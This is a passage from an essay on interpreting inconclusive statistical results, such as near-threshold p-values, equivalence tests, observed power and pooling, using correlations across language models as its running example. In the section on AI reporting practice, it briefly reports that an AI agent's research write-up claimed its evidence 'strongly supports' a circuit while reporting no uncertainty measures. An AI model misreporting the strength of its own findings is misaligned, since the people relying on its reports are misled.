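This phrase implies that the p-value would have fallen below the threshold with more models. We can calculate the probability of this once we say how plausible each true correlation was before the experiment. The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats every value on Fisher's z scale as equally plausible. With this prior, the true value after the experiment follows a normal curve centred on the estimate, 0.377, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

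Now add sixteen models, which doubles the information, because n − 3 − k rises from 16 to 32:

1. The estimate from the new models alone would differ from 0.377 for two reasons. The true value is uncertain by 0.25, and the new estimate has its own standard error of 0.25. Together they give a standard deviation of √(0.25² + 0.25²), or 0.354.
2. The combined estimate is the average of the old and new ones. The old one is fixed, so the average has half that standard deviation, 0.177.
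3. The combined estimate's standard error is 1/√32, also 0.177. Dividing by it gives a test statistic centred on 0.377/0.177 = 2.13, with a standard deviation of 1.
4. The statistic is now 1.51. The p-value rises if the new statistic is closer to zero than that, which happens 27% of the time. It falls below 0.05 (two-sided) if the statistic exceeds 1.96, which happens 57% of the time.

If the new data add a fraction f of the original information, the new statistic has a mean of 1.51 × √(1 + f) and a standard deviation of √f. With four more models, f = 4/16, so the mean is 1.69 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The p-value then rises 36% of the time and falls below 0.05 only 29% of the time.

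Wood, Freemantle and colleagues (2014), in *Trap of trends to statistical significance*, made the same calculation for clinical trials. The answer depends only on the p-value and the relative amount of new data, so adding 10 pairs of patients to 100 has the same effect as adding 1,000 to 10,000. If a trial has a p-value of 0.08, adding 10% more patients has a 39% chance of raising it, adding 20% more has a 35% chance, and doubling the number has a 23% chance. Even adding ten times the original number of patients would raise the p-value about 10% of the time. With 20% more patients, the result would remain non-significant more than half the time.

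Gelman's *Statistical challenges in estimating small effects* gives an example of a result just short of significance. Among the children of people on the 1995 and 1996 lists of the "50 most beautiful people", 56.6% were girls, with a standard error of 4.3 points. The usual share is about 48.5%, so the two-sided p-value was about 0.06. After four more years of lists, the share was 47.7%, slightly below the usual figure.

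Researchers also use the word "trend" in only one direction. Laven and Yang (2025), in *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research*, point out that if a p-value of 0.06 is a trend towards significance, 0.04 should be a trend away from it, yet they have never seen anyone write that. If the two-sided p-value in the example had been 0.04, adding four more models would indeed have made the result non-significant about 25% of the time. Wood and colleagues found little difference between the two sides of the threshold. Doubling the size of a trial raises the p-value 21% of the time when it starts at 0.05 and 23% of the time when it starts at 0.08.

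A trend in the ordinary sense requires several results in sequence. If the researchers had tested ten, fifteen and then twenty models and the estimate had stayed near 0.36, they could describe how it developed as the sample grew. A single p-value can't show whether a result is moving towards significance.

### "The direction is probably right"

With the flat prior, the probability that the true adjusted correlation is positive is 93%. This is one minus the one-sided p-value, and the equality holds only because the prior is flat. (A uniform prior on the correlation itself, used earlier for the Bayes factors, gives 92%.)

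The flat prior is generous because it has no upper limit. It makes a true correlation between 0 and 0.24 no more plausible than one between 0.91 and 0.94, since both ranges cover 0.25 on the z scale. Few researchers would expect those ranges to be equally likely for a new internal signal. Small true effects are more common, and when the true effect is small, the sign of the estimate is largely luck. If the true correlation were 0.05, the estimate from an experiment with twenty models would have the wrong sign about 42% of the time.

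van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, looked for evidence that small effects are more common. Published results are a poor guide, because journals favour significant ones. They therefore collected 732 test statistics from 51 medical articles that screened many candidate predictors before building a final model, and so reported weak results along with strong ones. Larger statistics were steadily rarer.

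van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, used a much larger collection, the main results of 23,551 trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. A trial's test statistic is its true effect, measured in standard errors, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Since the amount of noise is known, it can be subtracted from the spread of the observed statistics, which leaves the distribution of true effects. That distribution can then serve as a prior for a new trial.

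Among trials with a two-sided p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, the estimate had the right sign 91% of the time. Between 0.10 and 0.50 the figure was 79%. The example's p-value of 0.13 is near the favourable end of the second range, and the fitted distribution gives about 86% for its statistic of 1.51. Using the same distribution for the predictions about new models makes them less favourable too:

| Outcome in the example | Flat prior | Prior from medical trials |
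| --- | --- | --- |
| The true correlation is positive | 93% | 86% |
| Four more models raise the p-value | 36% | 47% |
| Sixteen more models raise the p-value | 27% | 43% |
| Sixteen more models bring it below 0.05 | 57% | 38% |
| Twenty new models, tested alone, give a significant positive result | 37% | 21% |

If effects in language models were distributed like those in medical trials, adding four models would be nearly as likely to raise the p-value as to lower it.

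The same prior lowers the estimate itself from 0.36 to about 0.22. Unselected estimates are still right on average across many experiments on one true correlation, as noted earlier. But small correlations are more common than large ones, so among experiments that gave 0.36, more overestimate the true correlation than underestimate it. In the trials with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10, the median estimate was 1.74 times the true effect, so van Zwet and colleagues consider it misleading to treat exaggeration as a problem of significant results alone.

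How much a flat prior understates the chance of a wrong sign depends on the field. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) examined 178 comparisons with a placebo from phase 3 trials, which usually follow smaller trials with promising results. For a result exactly at the 5% threshold, the estimated chance of a wrong sign was about 3%, compared with 2.5% under a flat prior. The distribution for all Cochrane trials gives about 7%.

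Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, tried to learn from published results despite selective reporting. They had 326,060 test statistics from medical abstracts but used only those above 2.1, where they assumed that the size of a result no longer affected its chance of publication. For a trial with a statistic of 2.22 (p = 0.03), they estimated at least a 91% probability that the observed effect had the right sign, but only a 31% to 33% chance that an identical trial would again be significant. The example's statistic of 1.51 is below the 2.1 cutoff, so applying their method to it would require extrapolation.

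Nobody has a comparable collection of correlations across language models. Van Zwet and colleagues warn that their numbers don't transfer to other fields, though they expect the pattern to hold wherever studies have low power. Researchers whose theory had already correctly predicted several positive correlations could justify a figure above 86%, while those who picked X from a long list of signals should use a lower one.

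These probabilities assume that the true correlation isn't exactly zero, so a direction can be fairly probable even when the Bayes factor for a nonzero correlation is close to 1. They also apply to the adjusted correlation as the researchers calculated it, and a noisy control variable can make that correlation positive on its own.

### "There is no effect"

A non-significant result does not show that there is no effect, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call the assumption that it does one of the most widespread misreadings in science.

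Laven and Yang describe a study of calves fed either 4 or 8 litres of milk a day. Later, 63% of those fed 4 litres and 73% of those fed 8 litres conceived at first service, and the study's conclusion was that the milk allowance had no effect. From the published figures, Laven and Yang calculated an adjusted difference of 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.8 to 22.2. They add that an estimate of exactly zero with an equally wide interval would have shown just as little, though readers would probably have found it more convincing.

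An equivalence test can support a claim that an effect is negligible. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual version to psychologists. Researchers choose the smallest correlation they would care about, positive or negative, which sets an upper and a lower bound. The null hypothesis is that the true correlation is at least that strong in either direction. They reject it if two one-sided tests are both significant, one showing that the correlation is below the upper bound and the other that it is above the lower bound. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds.

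With a bound of 0.3, or 0.310 on the z scale, the lower test gives (0.377 + 0.310)/0.25 = 2.75, so the researchers can rule out correlations of −0.3 or below (p = 0.003). The upper test needs a value of −1.645 or less but gives (0.377 − 0.310)/0.25 = 0.27 (p = 0.61). It fails because the estimate is itself above the bound. The 90% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.66, so the only positive correlations the researchers can exclude are those stronger than 0.66.

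Even if the adjusted correlation had been exactly zero, the 90% interval would have extended 1.645 × 0.25 = 0.411 in each direction on the z scale, or 0.39 as a correlation. With twenty models and one control, no result can therefore pass the usual equivalence test with a bound below about 0.39.

Researchers need many more models to have a good chance of passing the equivalence test. If the true correlation is zero, 80% power requires a bound of at least 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93 standard errors. For a bound of 0.3, which is 0.310 after Fisher's z-transformation, the standard error must be at most 0.310/2.93 = 0.106, which takes about 94 models.

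| Bound | Models needed for any result to pass | Models needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 13 | 33 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 52 |
| 0.3 | 33 | 94 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 213 |
| 0.1 | 273 | 855 |

Studies of people can recruit samples this large. *Thermal Perceptual Thresholds are typical in Autism Spectrum Disorder* used a bound of 0.3 for Spearman correlations and had 95% power with 142 participants, but only 47% among the adults alone. A 2026 study, *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, preregistered a bound of 0.15. With that bound and one control variable, a study of language models would need about 379 models for 80% power.

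Shieh (2021), in *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, argues that the usual equivalence test is too strict in small samples. When the sample is so small that no estimate can pass, the test's error rate is zero instead of the intended 5%. Shieh's alternative widens the range of passing estimates until the error rate is exactly 5% when the true correlation is at the equivalence bound, so some estimates can pass however small the sample is.

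In the example, with a bound of 0.3, an estimate between about −0.03 and 0.03 would pass. This keeps the stated error rate, but a pass would be weak evidence. It would happen 11% of the time if the true correlation were zero and 5% of the time if it were 0.3, so it would favour zero over 0.3 by only about 2 to 1. The usual test is stricter, which gives readers a better idea of what twenty models can show.

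Researchers have to choose the equivalence bound before they see the data. Otherwise, a team that saw the interval from −0.03 to 0.66 could pick a bound of 0.7 and claim equivalence, even though nobody would call a correlation of 0.6 negligible.

### "The confound explains it"

The unadjusted correlation of 0.55 is significant and the adjusted one of 0.36 is not. This difference in significance does not show that model size accounts for the association, because showing that would require comparing the correlations themselves.

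The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern pointed out in the title of a 2006 article that the difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant. Gelman's 2005 blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, gives an example in which one experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, both with a standard error of 10. The first is clearly significant (p = 0.012) and the second clearly isn't. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so chance could easily have produced it.

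The problem also affects results far from the threshold. A later post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most people would ignore the first and trust the second. Their test statistics are 1.28 and 2.81. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference of 1.53 has a standard error of 1.41, so it isn't statistically significant.

Researchers make this mistake even after running the right comparison. Laven and Yang discuss an experiment on lame cows in which a painkiller significantly raised the animals' pain threshold and a placebo did not. The study also compared the two groups directly and found no significant difference, but its abstract still credited the painkiller. Twenty years later, another paper cited the experiment as evidence that such drugs help, along with two critiques of it. A study of language models could easily make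 the same error if it found a significant correlation of 0.70 among ten base models and a non-significant one of 0.40 among ten instruction-trained models, and concluded that the two correlations differ. The p-value for the difference would be about 0.4.

In the example, the two correlations come from the same twenty models, so they tend to rise and fall together and Gelman's formula doesn't apply. *Correlations redux* derives confidence intervals for differences between simple and partial correlations that account for this overlap. With the three pairwise correlations in the example, a large-sample calculation gives the drop of 0.19 a standard error of about 0.12 and a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.42. This calculation is rough with only twenty models, but the estimate of the drop is clearly imprecise.

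The adjusted estimate leads to the same conclusion. The data fit a true adjusted correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.34) somewhat better than one of zero (p = 0.13). A true value of 0.55 would mean that adjusting for size made no difference.

Swapping the roles of X and size shows that the argument is weak. Size and Y correlate at 0.50, which is significant (p = 0.025). After adjustment for X, the correlation falls to (0.50 − 0.55 × 0.60)/√(0.6975 × 0.64) = 0.25, which is not significant (p = 0.30). By the same reasoning, X would explain away the association between size and Y. The two conclusions can't both be right, because each attributes one variable's association with Y entirely to the other variable.

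None of this rules out model size as an explanation. Parameter count is only a rough measure of capability, which is an equally good reason for doubt whether or not the adjusted correlation is significant.

### "The study was well powered, so the null holds"

After an experiment, some software reports the test's observed power, which is the power it would have if the true effect equalled the estimated one. Advocates argue that a non-significant result is evidence for the null hypothesis if the test had high power, but shows nothing if the power was low.

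Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that observed power can't support this argument, because it is only the p-value in another form. In the example, observed power is the probability that a statistic centred on 1.51 exceeds 1.96, which is 33%. Any two-sided test of this kind with a p-value of 0.13 has the same observed power, whether it used twenty models or twenty thousand. Observed power is about 50% at a p-value of 0.05 and lower at any higher p-value, so a non-significant result from such a test never has the high observed power that the argument requires.

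Two experiments with p-values of 0.06 and 0.6 have observed powers of 47% and 8%. The first provides more evidence against the null hypothesis because its p-value is much lower. Someone who used observed power to interpret the results would conclude the opposite, that the first experiment supports the null hypothesis more strongly because it failed to reach significance despite having more power.

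A subtler mistake is to rule out an effect because the test had high power to detect it and the result was non-significant. The researchers in the example had about 79% power to detect a true correlation of 0.60, but their non-significant result doesn't show that the true correlation is below 0.60. That value lies well inside the 95% interval, and its p-value is 0.21, so it fits the data better than zero does. Hoenig and Heisey give a more extreme case, in which a test had 97% power to detect an effect that was still inside the 95% interval after a non-significant result.

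Ignoring the estimate and using only the fact that the result wasn't significant is a mistake, because the two can favour opposite hypotheses. A non-significant result has a 95% chance of occurring if the true correlation is zero and a 21% chance if it is 0.60, which favours zero by more than 4 to 1. But the estimate was 0.36, and that exact value is about 1.4 times as probable if the true correlation is 0.60 as it is if the true correlation is zero, which slightly favours 0.60.

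Judging the null hypothesis by power also penalises precise experiments. Suppose a study of 400 models found an adjusted correlation of 0.11. That is significant (p = 0.03), so someone who requires a non-significant result couldn't call the correlation negligible. Yet its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.19, so it passes an equivalence test with a bound of 0.2. Hoenig and Heisey recommend confidence intervals and equivalence tests instead, because with those methods, better data make it easier to show that an effect is small.

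A power calculation done after an experiment avoids this fault if the effect size is chosen without looking at the estimate. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects to treating calculations made beforehand as always desirable and later ones as always suspect. The researchers in the example had 24% power to detect a true correlation of 0.3, and they would have got the same figure before the experiment or a year afterwards. It shows that a non-significant result was likely even if X mattered, but not whether X matters.

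### Pooling studies and choosing the next experiment

An inconclusive result can still be useful, for example as part of a larger body of data. Wood and colleagues object strongly to describing results just short of significance as trends, but they accept that some are "interesting hints".

Suppose four teams each test twenty different models and find adjusted correlations of 0.36, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.25. None is significant in a two-sided test. With 24% power, four studies of a true correlation of 0.3 would all be non-significant about a third of the time, so counting significant results can miss a real correlation. Averaging the estimates on the z scale gives 0.304, with a standard error of 0.125, compared with 0.25 for each study. The pooled correlation is 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.50 and a p-value of 0.015. Laven and Yang reject the phrase "no evidence" for a non-significant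 result because a positive estimate with a wide interval is some evidence, and it can be combined with evidence from other studies.

The calculation requires four independent samples of models, which are hard to get. Four hospitals can recruit different patients, but four teams working on open language models will probably choose many of the same ones. If all four used the same twenty models, their results would share most of the sampling error, and pooling would mainly reduce the noise in measuring X and Y. Pooling also doesn't correct a shared flaw in the control, such as using parameter count as a stand-in for capability.

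Selective reporting does even more damage. If there is no true correlation and teams publish only when the one-sided p-value is below 0.10, the published correlations will average about 0.41. Pooling four of them would typically give a p-value below 0.001. In medicine, Chen and colleagues estimate that a significant result is 7 to 25 times as likely as a non-significant one to appear in an abstract. Results just short of significance are therefore useful for pooling only if teams also publish the results that fall far short, and nobody can tell from a single paper whether they did.

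Weak evidence can also help researchers choose a follow-up experiment, which requires much less certainty than publishing a claim because a wrong choice only loses some time. A team that has measured ten signals and can pursue only one should usually pick the one with the strongest adjusted correlation, if the controls are equally good.

Raising X artificially in a single model, as suggested earlier, would be a better follow-up than simply repeating the first experiment. Under the prior from medical trials, a repeat with twenty new models would give a significant positive result only about one time in five. If the true correlation is 0.22, the value to which that prior shrinks the estimate, a two-sided test needs about 160 models for 80% power. A team could run the single-model experiment overnight, since detecting an increase in Y from 20% to 25% with 80% power would take about 1,100 prompts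 with the change and 1,100 without it. The result would apply only to that model, but the team could repeat the test on a second and third model if the first showed an effect.

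## How to report an inconclusive result

Many teams describe a p-value just above the significance threshold in words that make it sound like a near success. Otte, Vinkers and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of 567,758 randomized controlled trials published over 30 years reveals trends*, searched the full text of those trials for 505 phrases that authors use for results just short of significance. At least one phrase appeared in 8.65% of the trials, and that share stayed stable from 1990 to 2020. The most common was "marginally significant", in 7,735 trials, followed by "all but significant" and "a nonsignificant trend". Among 11,926 p-values printed right after such phrases, the median was 0.06. Some of the phrases are harmless, such as "failed to reach statistical significance", which is usually an accurate description.

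Psychologists do this even more often. Olsson-Collentine, van Assen and Hartgerink (2019), in *The Prevalence of Marginally Significant Results in Psychology Over Time*, extracted 42,504 p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 from 70 journals. Researchers called almost 40% of them marginally significant, from 30% in clinical psychology to 45% in organisational psychology. The figure is rough because the search covered only words beginning with "margin" or "approach" near each p-value, so it would miss "trend" and could count an unrelated "approach". The share stayed constant or fell over time in every field. An earlier study reported a rise, but it counted articles with at least one such result, and the number of p-values per article had grown.

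Olsson-Collentine and colleagues advise against calling results "marginally significant" because p-values between .05 and .10 are weak evidence. Otte and colleagues want researchers to report the p-value with an effect size and a confidence interval, and to discuss whether the difference would matter to patients.

### Reporting practice in AI research

In AI research, a more basic problem is that many papers report no uncertainty at all. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that checks interpretability research by reading the report and running the code. The agent was tested on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by human researchers. Among the checks on whether a project's plan, results and conclusions fit together, projects most often failed the one for statistical significance. This check required error bars, confidence intervals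 or tests for the main results, with an explanation of the variability they captured. One AI-written report included none of these and said the evidence "strongly supports" its proposed circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's original performance.

The failure counts are probably somewhat high, because a project failed a check if any of three evaluator runs failed it. AI agents also produced two thirds of the projects, so the result is only a loose measure of what human researchers publish.

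In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, added a single question about uncertainty to its author checklist, asking whether authors had reported error bars, for example across random seeds. NeurIPS fully accepted "no" with a proper justification, such as the cost of computing. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, considers that question reasonable because many AI methods are random and it is good to know whether a result is stable. Recht objects to the "statistics creep" that began in 2023, when the question expanded to include statistical significance.

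*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reproduces the 2026 version, under which authors should report error bars, intervals or significance tests at least for the main claims. They should also explain which source of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors.

Authors who report no measure of uncertainty can still explain why. *Rollout Cards* (2026) gives exact counts and score changes instead of error bars because it regrades existing outputs with fixed rules. That is sensible for a claim about those outputs. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) argues that a benchmark's merit doesn't depend on the significance of individual scores. This may be true of the benchmark, but anyone who uses it to rank methods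 will need to know how uncertain the scores are.

The question does not cover how many tests the authors ran, whether their units are independent, or how to word a result that misses the threshold. For the wording, the item on claims in NeurIPS's *paper information checklist* is more useful. Under that item, the claims in the abstract and introduction should match the results, including how far the results can be expected to generalise.

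Software can make the calculations routine, but not the wording. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a library that turns a table of scores on individual questions into a sentence reporting the difference between two models, its 95% interval, the test, the p-value and the number of questions. To demonstrate it, Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

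The three non-significant gaps are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points. By the standard formula, their uncorrected p-values lie between about 0.017 and 0.029, so all three would have been significant without the correction. The answers to individual questions weren't public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had taken different tests. Comparing them question by question would probably have been more precise, which is why Chandrahas calls three an upper bound. In the paper's conclusion, Chandrahas is less careful and promises that the library will show, for any leaderboard, "how many of its rank differences are noise", but a non-significant result shows only that a gap may be noise.

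### Near misses in two papers from 2026

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* studies 21 models and reports a p-value of 0.056 for one of its metrics, λ, when shuffling within families. Holmström and colleagues call this signal "too weak to characterize as a relationship". They are right to make no claim from it, and they print the exact p-value in the text. But "too weak" could mean that the association is small or that the evidence for it is poor, and only the second follows from a p-value of 0.056, so "too uncertain" would have been clearer. The summary table also marks λ as "n.s." (not significant), the same label it gives two metrics with far higher p-values.

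The paper states that one of those two, CKA, has no association at any level. Its correlation with transfer is 0.14, but with 21 models the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.31 to 0.54. The paper therefore treats one inconclusive result as too weak to count and another as showing no association.

*Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) is a better example to follow for most purposes. Yang and Wang gave 12 language models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Some problems specified loads or speeds beyond the point of collapse, so they had no solution and the model should have rejected them. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected none of the 10 impossible disk problems within 1% of the limit, and 5 of the 8 that were 3% to 6% beyond it.

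A permutation test of whether rejections increase with distance from the limit gave a p-value of 0.0056. This was the third lowest p-value from 17 such tests, so Holm's method multiplies it by 15, which gives 0.084. Yang and Wang report the counts, both p-values and the number of tests. They also state that they added the test after the first data collection and regard it as exploratory. Readers can see that the difference is large, with Wilson intervals of 0% to 28% and 31% to 86% for the two rejection rates, and why it needs to be tested on new data.

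They are equally open about a result whose significance depends on which tests are counted in the family. One prompt gave one point for a correct answer, minus nine for a wrong one and zero for declining. With this prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 14 of 20 impossible beams, up from 2. The adjusted p-value is 0.07 if the family includes all 40 comparisons of prompts, and 0.048 if it includes only the 28 that they had fixed before the main data collection. Either family is defensible. They report both p-values and label the planned tests, so readers can see how the choice of family affects the conclusion.

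The same prompt raised Claude Opus 5's rejections of impossible disks from 9 of 18 to all 18, with an adjusted p-value of 0.14. The prompt could add at most nine rejections, and nine changes in one direction can't give an uncorrected p-value below 0.0039. Even the largest possible improvement was therefore not significant after correction. A report of such a result should say that the test could not have reached significance after correction.

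Even this paper overstates a result once. When the problems stated their assumptions explicitly, Opus 5's rejections of impossible beams went from 0 to 5 of 20 (p = 0.0625) and Gemini's from 1 to 3 of 20 (p = 0.625). The results section gives these numbers, but the discussion states that the change "raises rejection in Opus 5 and Gemini". The data barely support that, particularly for Gemini. Authors should check the discussion against the results line by line, because discussions tend to omit qualifications that the results include.

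### The example, reported badly and well

Suppose the twenty models in the example come from four families of five, and each answered 400 prompts. Here is a bad report of the result:

> We analysed 8,000 responses from 20 language models. X strongly predicts Y (ρ = 0.55, p < 0.05). The relationship remains after controlling for model size, with a clear trend towards significance (p = 0.065). This suggests that X drives Y regardless of scale, and we expect the effect to reach significance with more models.

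Every number in this report is correct, but the first sentence could lead readers to think the sample size is 8,000, and they can't tell that 0.065 comes from a one-sided test. The report also leaves out the adjusted correlation and its interval, which readers need most. "Drives" makes a causal claim from a correlation, and there is little evidence for the forecast about more models. The opposite report, "the association disappeared once we controlled for size (p = 0.13)", would be just as bad. Either version could justify a "yes" to NeurIPS's question about significance, since both include a test of the main claim.

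A good report needs more space:

> We measured X and Y in 20 open language models, five from each of four families, with 400 prompts per model. Models with more X showed more Y (Spearman's ρ = 0.55, 95% interval 0.14 to 0.80, p = 0.012). After we adjusted for the rank of parameter count, the correlation was 0.36 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.70, two-sided p = 0.13). The adjusted result is inconclusive because the data are consistent with both no association beyond size and a strong one. We registered these two tests, in this order, before we measured X or Y. We predicted positive correlations but planned two-sided tests because we would also have reported a negative one. We measured no other signal and tried no other control. The intervals treat the 20 models as independent. If family accounts for half the remaining variance in both X and Y, the adjusted interval widens to about −0.40 to 0.83.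 Parameter count is also a rough measure of capability. If its reliability is as low as 0.55, capability could explain the whole association. Our plan set 0.3 as the smallest correlation of interest. A study of about 95 unrelated models would have at least 80% power to detect a correlation of that size and, if the true correlation is zero, about 80% power to rule out correlations that strong.

The units and their families come first because every later number depends on them.

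The raw and partial correlations both appear with their intervals, so readers can see how much the adjustment changed the estimate and its uncertainty. I would add a table of each model's family, size, X and Y, which fits on a page for twenty models. Readers can use it to try another control or shuffle the values within families, and anyone who later pools several studies can find the models that appear in more than one.

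The p-values are exact because rounding tends to favour the authors. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* (de Winter and Dodou, 2015) describes a check of two psychology journals in which 19% of the p-values given as 0.05 in 1965, and 42% in 2005, were higher values that authors had wrongly rounded down.

The good report includes its second paragraph because readers can't work out any of that information from the data. If the researchers had registered a one-sided test, they would give 0.065 as the p-value, call it one-sided, and state that it missed the registered threshold of 0.05. If they had chosen the direction after seeing the estimate, they would give only the two-sided value. If they measured no other signal, saying so is as informative as a list of tests. The report gives the order of the two tests because it shows why neither needs a correction.

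The word "inconclusive" could become a euphemism for failure, so the report immediately explains it by naming two possibilities that the data can't exclude. Mentioning only one of them will steer readers towards it. For example, "we can't rule out a strong association" is true here, but on its own it is a softer version of "trending towards significance".

The proposed sample size is based on 0.3, the smallest correlation the team had decided it would care about, because the estimate of 0.36 comes from only twenty models and is too unreliable to plan with. The proposed study would also be useful whichever way it came out, whereas one sized only for power to detect an effect could produce another inconclusive result. If that many unrelated models don't exist, the report can propose the single-model experiment instead.

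### What belongs in the abstract

Many readers see only the abstract, where selection is strongest. de Winter and Dodou searched abstracts from 1990 to 2013 and found that the share of papers with a p-value between 0.041 and 0.049 grew about tenfold, while the share with a p-value between 0.051 and 0.059 grew less than fourfold.

If the research question is whether X matters beyond model size, the abstract has to include the adjusted result, even though it is inconclusive. One sentence is enough: "X correlated with Y across 20 models (ρ = 0.55), but we could not determine whether this holds beyond model size (adjusted ρ = 0.36, 95% interval −0.11 to 0.70)." An abstract that gave only the first correlation would be accurate but misleading, because most readers would assume the authors had dealt with such an obvious confound.

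If the adjusted correlation is a side question, the abstract can omit it, as long as no claim in the abstract depends on it. Yang and Wang's abstract, for example, is about models that accept impossible designs. They report the adjusted p-value of 0.084 for their exploratory result on disks only in the supplement.

### Whether anyone will publish it

A team that reports a result as inconclusive may find it harder to publish than a team that calls the same result a "trend". This gives a doctoral student with one study of twenty models an incentive to write "trend". De Winter and Dodou cite a count by Daniele Fanelli in which the share of papers that supported their main hypothesis rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007. They question some of Fanelli's comparisons between fields and countries, but not the general finding that journals prefer positive results.

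Methodologists reply that journals should judge a paper on the soundness of its method, not on its result. Journals such as *Cortex* began doing this in 2013 with registered reports. Authors submit the question, design and analysis plan before they collect data. Reviewers can ask for changes, and the journal then commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan. Reviewers later check that they did, and the authors label any unplanned analyses. Calling a p-value of 0.065 marginally significant therefore doesn't improve the paper's chance of publication.

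Registered reports do seem to change what journals publish. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens reported that the data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports in psychology and 96% of 152 ordinary articles. Selective publication may not account for all of this 52-point gap, since authors may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, but that choice alone is hard to accept as the full explanation.

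Registered reports suit AI research less well. Conferences review finished papers on a fixed schedule, and developers may replace the models a study plans to test during the months it takes to approve the plan. NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) include "Negative Results" among the contribution types authors can choose, which helps well-powered studies that find no effect. An inconclusive study is harder to fit into this category, because it hasn't shown that the effect is absent.

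An inconclusive result is easiest to publish in a paper that also has firmer results, as in both of the 2026 papers above. The example could be the first half of a paper, with the single-model experiment as the second. Reviewers of a registered report would probably have asked for that experiment at the start, because they would have seen from the plan how little statistical power twenty models give.
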